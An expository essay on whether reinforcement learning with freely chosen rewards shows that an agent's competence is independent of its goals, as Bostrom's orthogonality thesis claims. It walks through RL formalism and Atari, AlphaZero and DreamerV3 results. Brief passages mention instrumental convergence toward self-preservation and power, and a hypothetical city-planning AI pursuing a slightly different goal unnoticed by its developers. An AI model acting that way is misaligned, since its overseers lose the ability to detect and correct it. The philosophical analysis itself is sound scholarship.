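# Reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards as evidence that competence does not depend on goals

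## Rewards, policies and the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what the agent ultimately wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as a claim about possible artificial minds, and it has become a standard premise in arguments that very capable AI could be dangerous. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software by trial and error. A program acts, a rule turns the result into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program to increase that number. The programmer is free to choose the rule. Some philosophers and AI researchers have argued, roughly, that reinforcement learning is a working demonstration of the thesis, because the same algorithm can produce skilled programs under many different rules.

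### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point is a possible agent. In principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. Earning money is not a final goal for someone who wants money only to buy food. In Bostrom's deliberately odd examples, an AI might count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as it can.

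Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so a mind can be highly intelligent while pursuing something that most people would find pointless or vile. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan extremely well. Anyone who wants "intelligence" to include good sense about ends will reject the thesis, but that dispute is largely about the definition of a word. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that changing the definition would not change how powerful the machine is.

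Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he distinguishes what is logically possible from what is easy to build. People who knew how to build the intelligence might still find it hard to give it the goal they had chosen. Every design also doesn't have to suit every goal. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical reward-maximizing agent whose goals can only be functions of its own sensory input. It would be hard to rework that design to aim at, say, large diamonds in the outside world.

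Critics of the orthogonality thesis tend to argue that knowledge and values develop together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis on this ground: what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, and a bitter taste is both information and a warning. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that to overturn the thesis, a critic must show that an agent needs particular final goals in order to have, or to learn, particular problem-solving abilities. The evolutionary case does not obviously show this. It gives a reason to think that evolution built knowledge and values together, but leaves open whether an engineer could build them separately. Reinforcement learning is a natural place to look for an answer, because an engineer chooses the quantity that training increases.

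### The terms of reinforcement learning

The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent often receives only a partial view of the state, called an *observation*. For example, a robot in a maze detects only the nearest walls.

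Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists six components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor. The reward function assigns a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. A researcher can change it without changing the transition function, which describes how the environment works.

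A *policy* is the learned mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*.

Reward measures a single step. What the agent should maximize is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

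Here $r_t$ is the reward at time *t*, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded.

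The *value function* of a policy gives the return to expect from a state if the agent follows that policy from there on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi]$$

An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy beats. Its value function, written V*, satisfies Bellman's equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')] \right)$$

The value of a state under the best possible behaviour is the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to.

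An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of seven squares with a door at each end. The reward is 1 for reaching the right-hand door, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else. The optimal policy is to step right every time. The third step earns the reward, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9², or 0.81. If the reward is moved to the left-hand door, the squares, actions and transition function stay the same, but the optimal policy is now to step left every time. The best return is still 0.81, so in this small world an agent can be equally competent at pursuing either goal.

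Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy, whatever its reward function. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that at least one such policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The theorem guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but not that a particular learner will find one in the time available.

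For seven squares, an agent can keep its values in a table with one entry per square, but no table could hold an entry for every possible camera image. *Deep* reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network of many layers, which computes an action or a value from the input. Training adjusts the network's weights. The network can apply what it has learned to situations that resemble earlier ones, though it can also generalize incorrectly.

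### Agents with and without a model of the world

A *model-free* agent learns how to act without learning to predict its environment. Some model-free methods adjust the policy directly to increase return. Others learn a value for each action in each state and pick the action with the highest value. Many combine the two, using the learned values to make the policy updates more stable.

A *model-based* agent learns a model before or while it learns a policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the model as an optional component that mimics the behaviour of the environment. A planner uses the model to compare courses of action before the agent takes any of them. Model-based methods are attractive because they can need fewer interactions with the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* describes model-free methods as potentially very sample-inefficient, meaning that they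 may need a great many interactions to find a good policy.

The difference matters to the thesis because the two designs store the goal in different places. In the corridor, a model-free agent that has learned to reach the right-hand door has a table of values, and each entry is a forecast of reward at that door. If the reward moves, every forecast is wrong. A model of the corridor records that a step left leads one square left, which is true whichever door has the reward, so a planner given a new reward function can use the same model at once. A model-based agent therefore looks much more like Bostrom's picture, in which general knowledge is separate from a replaceable goal.

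The separation is less clean in practice than in theory. Model-based methods often learn the reward function along with the transitions. The agent also learns from experience it gathers by acting, so if it has spent its whole training near the right-hand door, its model of the left end may be poor. Some model-free policies take a description of the goal as an input, so whether an agent is model-based or model-free does not determine whether an engineer can redirect it.

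### The argument from reward to goals

In these terms, return stands in for intelligence and reward stands in for the final goal. Return can represent intelligence because Bostrom's notion of intelligence is instrumental, and an agent that collects a high return in a difficult environment has shown some kind of instrumental skill. The case for using reward to represent goals rests on the *reward hypothesis*, which many researchers in the field accept and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

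*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose parts cannot be compared or traded off against one another, because a single number puts them all on one scale. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also refers to earlier examples of preference orderings that no Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step, can express. Even on a charitable view, then, reward functions can express not quite every goal, though still an enormous range that includes counting sand and making paperclips.

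With the substitutions in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The reward function is a free parameter of the learning algorithm. A programmer can replace it and leave the rest of the algorithm alone.
2. Agents become skilled under very different reward functions.
3. So skill does not depend on what the reward pays for.
4. So capable trained systems can have almost any final goal.

Dung writes that training can make a system excellent at optimizing more or less any reward function, and he concludes that reward and skill are independent. He offers this, with several caveats, as "some reason" to believe the orthogonality thesis.

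Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *Reward is enough*. They were then researchers at DeepMind, studying how to produce general intelligence rather than what such an intelligence would want. They imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this really well in a world like ours, it might have to recognize pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. Many other rewards would demand much the same abilities, so Silver and colleagues suggest that whether intelligence emerges may "often be orthogonal" to the goal the agent receives.

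This adds a reason, missing from the bare argument, why skill should not depend on reward: perception, planning and persuasion are useful for nearly everything. It is a conjecture, though, and the word "often" limits its claim.

Step 1 is safe, since it only describes how the algorithms are set up. Step 2 has to be tested by experiment. The argument's three weak points are all in the two inferences.

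*Not all rewards are equally learnable.* Step 3 moves from the rewards that researchers have tried to rewards in general. Suppose an agent on a circular track can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and begins by choosing at random. If it receives a reward of 1 for each clockwise step, it can tell its two actions apart almost immediately. If it receives 1 only after thirty clockwise steps in a row, it will need about two billion steps, on average, before it sees any reward. The optimal policy is the same in both cases. Dung concedes in a footnote that the reward must not be too sparse. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent will need, and add that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Step 1 allows a free choice of reward, but some rewards take vastly more experience to learn from than others.

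*A reward is not a final goal.* Step 4 replaces what training rewards with what the system pursues for its own sake. The reward function is part of the training process, which produces a policy that can run without a reward signal. An agent that always steps right in the seven-square corridor gets the full return, and its behaviour fits a goal of reaching the door, a goal of going right, or no goal beyond a fixed habit. We cannot tell these apart from the training reward alone. Dung connects reward to goal by using "goal" in a deflationary sense, in which attributing a goal means describing a pattern in behaviour. That usage is defensible, but the thesis matters for safety because of what a system would do in circumstances unlike its training, where two policies with identical training returns can behave quite differently.

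Results from narrow agents may not carry over to general ones. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that standard, an agent that masters one game has very little intelligence, however high its score, so a thousand such agents with different rewards would fill only the low end of Bostrom's graph. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples are far narrower than the environments that animals face. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could also train the ability to solve many complex real-world tasks. If only some could, general ability would limit which rewards an agent could have been trained on, and perhaps therefore which goals it could have. Large language models, whose abilities are much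 broader than a game-player's, are a further complication because they learn from human writing before any reward training, so their skill did not originally come from an arbitrary reward.

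## Three readings of the thesis and what training results can show about each

The argument from reinforcement learning concludes that capable trained systems *can* have almost any final goal, and the word "can" leaves the strength of that conclusion open. People use the orthogonality thesis to make at least three different claims:

- The *possibility reading* is that, for almost any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist somewhere in the space of designs.
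- The *training reading* is that realistic training can produce a capable system with almost any goal its developers choose, without a large extra cost.
- The *independence reading* is that, among the systems people actually build, a system's capability is little or no guide to its goals.

Someone can accept the possibility reading and reject both of the others. Similarly, a bridge of solid gold is possible, but no town could build one for the price of a steel bridge, and no traveller should expect to cross one.

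A training result supports a reading only if the result was more likely with the reading true than with it false. For a reading R and a result E, the odds on R change like this:

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(\neg R \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \neg R)}$$

If a critic of the reading would have predicted the same result, the last fraction is close to 1 and nobody should change their mind. The strength of the evidence for each reading therefore depends heavily on what its critics expect to see.

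### The possibility reading

Bostrom defends a possibility claim, largely by answering the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind might come to hold certain beliefs about what is good, and that those beliefs would move it to act. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire, which would defeat the objection. Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume, so he offers three other replies. An agent might have desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. High intelligence might not produce the motivating beliefs. Or it might be possible to build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

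Arbital separates a weak and a strong form of the thesis. Under the weak form, some possible agent optimizes for paperclips, because making them is a tractable goal. Under the strong form, such an agent also faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Suppose aliens offered people enormous wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. If the strong form is true, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well as people, or a superintelligence, working for the money. The strong form would be false if an agent could keep this goal only by being too unintelligent to notice that paperclips are pointless. It is consistent with some goals being impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

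The strong form has drawn more doubt. In the comments on the Arbital article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an agent's goal may have to shape its behaviour in some detail. If so, an agent with a complicated goal must do slightly more work than one with a simple goal. He thought 99% confidence in orthogonality was "way too high", even for a version that let the agent be half as efficient as its rivals, though he would still have called that version very likely.

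Before defending the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need, say, twenty years to check what its goal was. In his first argument, any measurable goal can supply a reward signal, and AIXI, an idealized agent, would maximize whatever signal it was given. Because AIXI is uncomputable, Armstrong imagines a being with AIXI's resources designing and training a smaller AI to serve the being's goal in the real world. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goal G, even this designer would fail, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G.

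This is a good way to show how much someone must accept to deny the thesis. It is weaker as an argument for the thesis, because AIXI, like AIXI-tl, can only pursue its own input signal.

Would a real trained agent help? The possibility reading has the form

$$\text{for nearly every pair } (i, g), \quad \exists\, a \in D : \; I(a) \geq i \;\text{ and }\; G(a) = g$$

where D is the set of possible designs, I(a) is the intelligence of agent *a* and G(a) is its final goal. For nearly every combination of intelligence level and goal, at least one possible agent has both. A trained agent can supply an example for one goal, at its own level of intelligence and below. For its own class of agents, that is conclusive. If someone claims that no neural network can learn to lose at chess on purpose, a single network that reliably loses to weak opponents refutes them, and it makes no difference how many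 earlier attempts failed or what the training cost.

But critics of the possibility reading think that a mind able to understand morality would be different from a chess program. As Armstrong remarks, nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to refuse to detonate because people will die. The critics, like Bostrom, expect game-playing agents to chase any score at all. Because both sides predict this result, the fraction in the odds formula is near 1, and even a thousand skilled agents with strange rewards should move a reader very little on whether a *superintelligent* paperclip-maximizer is possible. Failures wouldn't move a reader much either, since the claim is only that some design would work, and researchers have tried a tiny share of the designs.

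Most of the support for the possibility reading has to come from arguments like Armstrong's, which I think are strong. But the reading supports only a modest conclusion. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a summary of a philosophy paper on AI and human extinction, combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and concludes that a superintelligence *might* have a goal at odds with human existence.

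### The training reading

The training reading is a claim about what minds developers can get by training on a finite budget, since they can't pick a finished one from the space of possible designs. Arbital describes something close to this as *value loadability*, the claim that at least one humanly feasible way of building advanced agents leaves developers free to choose the goal. Dung's inference from reward functions to the thesis also belongs under this reading, because it starts from what training can do.

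Armstrong argues for a similar claim by describing machines that people could assemble if they could build human-level AI. In one, an AI values its survival above everything else, and a simple routine measures progress towards some goal and erases the AI if progress stops. The AI therefore pursues that goal in order to survive. In another, a superintelligent question-answerer predicts the consequences of each available action, and a human-level AI with goal G picks the action that best serves G.

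Armstrong adds that his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for agents people could build, but do not prove it. They also leave out how hard it would be to build an agent with a given goal. Bostrom himself thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values. If he is right, the training reading depends on how large the difference in difficulty is.

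Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts the possibility reading but objects to a picture of AI development that often comes with it, in which engineers make systems steadily smarter while someone else works out which goals to put into them. This picture assumes that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are separable processes, which Garfinkel calls the *process orthogonality thesis*. In a podcast interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he argued that the two are usually deeply entangled. An engineer who fits a thermostat with a metal strip that expands and cuts the current gives the device both the "goal" of a steady temperature and the ability to achieve it. A reinforcement learning agent begins by acting more or less at random, and at that stage it isn't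 useful to credit it with any goal. As feedback changes its policy, it begins to act as if it were trying to do something and gets better at doing it.

In an online exchange in 2020, a reader asked Garfinkel whether reinforcement learning suggested the opposite. The reader said general learning systems had succeeded in many different settings, citing DeepMind's work on Atari video games, where the game's score supplies the reward. Garfinkel answered that if process orthogonality were true, we could separate fairly cleanly the changes that affect an agent's capabilities from those that affect its goals. In practice, he said, changes commonly affect both, and a new agent's goals and capabilities "take shape together" during training.

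Garfinkel did grant that capabilities and goals can vary independently to some degree. Better hardware makes it easier to train agents for all sorts of tasks. And someone might be able to make Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, seem to be trying to lose by adding a minus sign in the right place in its code. Garfinkel expected the altered program to be worse at losing than the original was at winning, but thought it might still be pretty capable. He didn't explain why it would be worse, but one plausible reason is that Deep Blue's programmers also gave it rules for particular situations, and a minus sign elsewhere in the code would leave those rules steering it towards good moves.

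The reader replied that Deep Blue and a reinforcement learning agent each have only one final goal, to win or to maximize the score, and that this goal doesn't change as the system improves. Much of the disagreement between the reader and Garfinkel comes from what each of them calls the goal. If the goal is the reward function, it is complete before training starts and is obviously separate from the agent's skill. Garfinkel attributes a goal to a system only when doing so helps explain its behaviour, so by his usage an untrained agent has none. His usage suits the question better, because the orthogonality thesis is about what a system pursues, and a reward function doesn't pursue anything.

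Garfinkel's answer does not rule out the training reading, however. Even if goals and abilities always form together and cannot be separated afterwards, a developer might still be able to start again with a different reward and get an equally skilled agent with a different goal. Process orthogonality would then be false, but the training reading could still be true. The Atari results bear on *design-time orthogonality*, the ability to build an agent for any goal. The minus sign in Deep Blue is closer to *run-time orthogonality*, the ability of one built agent to switch between arbitrary goals, which can have drawbacks of its own.

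The training reading covers nearly all goals, so a single success is almost no evidence for it, and the strength of a longer list of successes depends on how the goals were chosen. Suppose researchers drew sixty goals at random and training succeeded on every one. If more than 5% of all goals were untrainable, this would have had less than a 5% chance of happening (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so it would be decent evidence for the training reading. Sixty successes on goals that researchers picked because they expected training to work would be much weaker evidence.

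There is also no neutral way to draw a goal at random, so any finding about "almost any goal" depends on how the goals were chosen. In a small world, a researcher could assign each state a random reward, but most of the results would have no pattern recognizable as a purpose. Goals drawn from a list of English descriptions would make a very different sample. Atari has a further problem as a test, because both the environment and the reward change from game to game. A cleaner experiment would keep the environment fixed and vary only the reward.

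The phrase "without a large extra cost" also needs a measure. A natural one begins with the *learnability of a reward*, meaning how much experience and computation a given learner needs to reach a set share, say 90%, of the best achievable return on that reward. If C(g) is the cost of training a capable agent with goal *g*, and $g_0$ is some ordinary goal for comparison, then the quantity of interest is

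$$\rho(g) = \frac{C(g)}{C(g_0)}$$

and the training reading is that ρ stays modest for almost every *g*. Some allowance has to be made for goals that are hard for everyone, as in Arbital's strong form. It would be silly to count it against the thesis that an agent needs more training to run a hospital than to step to the right.

C(g) should also be the least training that any reward for the goal requires, since one goal can correspond to many rewards. A developer who wants an agent that walks clockwise round the track described earlier will reward each step, rather than only thirty steps in a row. The difficulty of learning from the second reward is therefore evidence against the claim that every *reward* is easy to learn from, but not against the claim that every *goal* is easy to train.

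This defense works only if someone can find a reward that is easy to specify. Garfinkel's main example in the interview with Lempel and colleagues is a robot that cleans houses as well as a human cleaner. A programmer can write a reward for removing dust in a line of code, but a robot trained on it might throw out dusty valuables or tear open the cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody knows how to write a line of code that captures which objects belong in the bin. Researchers are working on methods that learn the reward from human feedback or from watching people clean, and Garfinkel argues that without such methods developers can't produce a house-cleaner that anyone would want to use. Dust removal and housekeeping might need similar amounts of computing, but housekeeping would still take far more work overall because its reward is so hard to specify. A measure that leaves out this work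 will make the training reading look stronger than it is.

Armstrong uses *Incompleteness* for the weakest claim that would contradict his thesis for superhuman AI, which is that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by people could have. If a similar view holds for present-day training, we should expect agents to fail or need vastly more training on whole families of goals, with the gap probably widening as tasks get harder. If the training reading is true, ρ should stay fairly flat across odd and ordinary goals, even as capability rises. Because these predictions differ, reinforcement learning experiments can provide stronger evidence about the training reading than about the possibility reading. A flat curve over a well-chosen sample of goals in one environment should be some evidence for the training reading, and it would be much stronger evidence if it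 held across a series of increasingly difficult environments.

### The independence reading

Suppose that the training reading were perfectly true and developers could give any system any goal for free. Capable systems might still have very predictable goals, because developers don't choose goals at random. For systems of capability *i*, the probability of ending up with goal *g* is

$$P(g \mid i) = \sum_h P(h \mid i)\, P(g \mid h, i)$$

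Here P(h|i) is the share of developers at that level who aim for goal *h*, and P(g|h,i) is the chance that training aimed at *h* produces *g*. If training always produces what the developers wanted, the second factor is 1 when *g* and *h* are the same and 0 otherwise, and the goals of finished systems match their developers' wishes. If nearly every company able to afford the largest systems then wanted a helpful assistant, while hobbyists with small systems wanted all kinds of things, capability would be a good guide to goals, even though every goal was equally easy to train.

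*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, accuses people worried about AI of shifting from the possibility reading to the independence reading. It maintains that arguments for possibility have virtually no bearing on what is likely. It partly blames the name, since many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The essay reports two small polls on what readers took the thesis to imply. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. Polls this small can't show how common the confusion is, and the essay acknowledges that respondents may have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication".

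Steven Byrnes, who describes himself as pessimistic about advanced AI, replied in the comments that the essay overstated how many experts make this mistake. He accepted something like independence across all possible intelligent algorithms, but pointed out that human programmers don't sample from them at random. Other commenters noted that the usual case for concern has further premises, such as *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, including resources and self-preservation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this claim has a comparable gap, because its leading defences don't establish a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will seek power.

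The proportion of possible minds with dangerous goals is a poor forecast of the minds that developers will build. Garfinkel illustrates the problem with counting possible designs by pointing out that most ways of arranging the windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open. With twenty windows, only one of the 1,048,576 arrangements has them all shut. Passengers are still right to expect shut windows, because engineers choose that arrangement on purpose. Bostrom doesn't make the mistake of forecasting from proportions. He says that if designers can give an agent the goal they intend, we may be able to predict something about its behaviour from who will build it and what they will want.

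Evidence that goals are independent of capability has to come from a population of systems, and the choice of population matters. Armstrong opens his paper with a list of eminent scientists, from the very humanitarian, such as Darwin, to the vindictive, such as Newton. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns minds that exist, but the list is short and Armstrong compiled it to make a point. A fair test for AI would survey the systems that developers build and check whether the mix of goals stays about the same at every level of capability, as it should if the two are independent, or shifts or narrows as capability rises.

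An experiment in which researchers assign the rewards can't show this. Suppose they train a hundred agents with randomly chosen rewards and find no relationship between skill and goal. The random assignment would already have removed any relationship that developers' choices create. Similarly, a doctor who assigns pills by coin toss can learn what the pills do, but not which patients would have chosen to take them. Training experiments can provide evidence about P(g|h,i), including how often training produces a goal that nobody intended, but not about P(h|i), which depends on what developers want, what customers will pay for and what regulators allow.

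The second factor could either widen or narrow the range of goals. Armstrong observes that if training fails to produce the intended goal, accidents and faulty implementation might make goals more varied rather than make them converge on a few. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that AIs in a fiercely competitive environment might rewrite their goals until nearly all of them had the same one. That would make goals highly predictable without making them good for people, so a failure of the independence reading isn't necessarily reassuring.

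Garfinkel expects the selection to be mostly benign, because nobody would keep training the dust-removing robot, let alone sell it, once it began tearing up couches. He also describes two ways this selection could fail. An AI that plans cities might act roughly as a human planner would while pursuing something slightly different, and its developers might not notice, because the harm from a bad city plan is much harder to see than a ruined couch. A malicious developer might also keep developing a system that any ordinary company would abandon.

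## One learning rule applied to many rewards

Reward appears only as a number in the formulas for two standard model-free methods, so a programmer can change the reward function without changing the rest of the algorithm.

### Where reward enters the update

Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible. After each step, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

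$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s'* is the state the agent has just reached, and α, the *learning rate*, scales the correction. r + γ max Q(s',a') is a slightly better-informed estimate of the same return, because it includes one reward the agent has actually received. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and *r* is the only part of it that comes from the reward function.

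Suppose the seven-square corridor has a reward of 1 at the right-hand door, every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first time the agent steps right from the sixth square, it reaches the door, and the estimate for that step rises to 0.5. On the next run, a step right from the fifth square brings no reward, but it leads to a square where the best estimate is 0.5, so its estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over many runs, the estimates for stepping right from squares six, five and four settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If the programmer moves the reward to the left-hand door, the estimates for stepping left from squares two, three and four settle at the same values.

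Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters, θ, directly. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and the return, $G_t$, sets how far to move in that direction. Reward affects the update only through the return. Many versions subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the usual return from that state, from $G_t$, so that an action becomes more likely only if it turned out better than usual.

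Suppose one parameter sets the agent's chance of stepping right from the middle square, and that chance starts at 50%. If the agent walks to the right-hand door and gets a return of 0.81, an update with α = 1 and no baseline raises the chance to about 60%. If the reward were at the left-hand door instead, walking there would raise the chance of stepping left by the same amount.

Neither formula depends on what the reward is for. A reward of 1 could stand for reaching a door or for adding a grain of sand to a pile. But the size of the reward does matter. If reaching the door gave a reward of 1,000, the same REINFORCE update would be a thousand times as large, and a single lucky run would leave the agent stepping right almost every time before it had tried the alternative. Anyone who wants to use the same settings on many tasks has to account for differences in reward size.

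### Atari and board games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table of Q-learning estimates with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). It takes the last four screen images as input and outputs an estimate for each available action. They used the same network design and settings on seven games, except that the agent skipped a different number of frames in Space Invaders. DQN beat earlier learning programs on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

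Scores vary so much between games that Mnih and colleagues adjusted the rewards to suit the learning rule. During training, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which let them use the same learning rate for every game. They noted that this might hurt performance, since the agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. Clipping the rewards in this way can also change which policy is best. If one target is worth 10 points and another is worth 200 but takes twice as long to hit, a player who wants a high score should aim for the 200-point target, while an agent trained on the clipped reward should aim for the 10-point one.

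By 2015 the test covered 49 games. DQN exceeded human level on 29 of them, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), but struggled with games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare or success takes long-range planning.

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network gives a probability for each move and a forecast, *v*, of the result, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) scored each finished game *z* = −1, 0 or +1 and trained the network both to reduce (z − v)² and to imitate the moves favoured by the search results. They used the same settings for all three games, except that they scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

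In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and beat an earlier DeepMind Go program 60–40. The boards and rules differ across the three games, but the reward is always for winning. AlphaZero is therefore evidence that one algorithm can learn to pursue the same goal in three environments, but its results don't show that the algorithm could learn to pursue almost any goal.

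### DreamerV3 and its failures

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested a wider range of rewards. They ran their algorithm, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks from eight benchmarks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 3D mazes and Minecraft. DreamerV3 trains three networks. A world model learns to predict observations and rewards, a critic estimates returns, and an actor chooses actions. The actor practises on sequences that the world model generates, and learns by a version of REINFORCE that replaces $G_t$ with

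$$\frac{R_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}$$

where $R_t$ is the estimated return, $v_t$ is the critic's forecast and *S* is a smoothed measure of the gap between high and low returns. Dividing by *S* brings tasks with enormous scores onto roughly the same scale as tasks with small ones. Because the divisor never falls below 1, the algorithm does not magnify noise when rewards are rare.

DreamerV3 matched or beat the best specialized methods on the benchmarks as a whole, using the same settings for every benchmark except the amount of training per step of experience. Hafner and colleagues chose that amount for each benchmark to fit the number of steps allowed.

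The averages conceal some bad failures. In an earlier preprint, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, gave scores for individual tasks. DreamerV3's median score across 57 Atari games was 830% of a human gamer's, on a scale where random play counts as 0%. A few of the games show how wide the spread was:

| Game | Random play | Human gamer | DreamerV3 |
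|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 30 | 384 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 1,852 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,965 |

In Skiing, the trained agent scored worse than random play. On Deep Sea, a small test of exploration, DreamerV3 scored 0, while an older method, Bootstrapped DQN, scored a perfect 1. DreamerV3's Atari scores, measured against human world records and capped at 100% per game, averaged only 38%.

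DreamerV3's headline result was in Minecraft, where it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human data or a specially designed sequence of lessons. It collected at least one in all ten training runs. But by the end of training, agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, and Hafner and colleagues had made the game easier to learn. In ordinary Minecraft, a player breaks a block by holding down a button, which takes hundreds of the agent's steps. An untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰ chance of doing this, so the researchers made blocks break much faster. The agent also received a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would have had to complete the whole sequence by chance before it received any reward.

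In a further experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues prevented either the reward signals or the task of reconstructing observations from shaping the representations in DreamerV3's world model. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction. This is good evidence that much of what the agent learns is not specific to its reward, as Silver, Singh and colleagues' pebble example would suggest. However, the reward still affects which parts of the environment the agent sees.

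### Update rules learned from experience

People wrote the update rules in Q-learning and REINFORCE. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh and colleagues had a neural network learn the rule instead. This *meta-network* takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent's policy and predictions should change. The researchers ran many agents, each in its own environment, and adjusted the meta-network to improve the agents' performance.

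Oh and colleagues trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train new agents on two unfamiliar benchmarks, ProcGen and DMLab. They added both benchmarks to the training set for a second version, Disco103, and tested the two versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the learned rules beat or were competitive with leading algorithms on several benchmarks, and that performance improved as they trained on more varied environments. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had described an earlier learned rule that reached "non-trivial" performance on Atari after training only on toy environments.

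The rule learned from Atari also succeeded in other games, which suggests that it did not depend very heavily on how Atari games award points. But people designed those games too, with rewards for recognizable progress.

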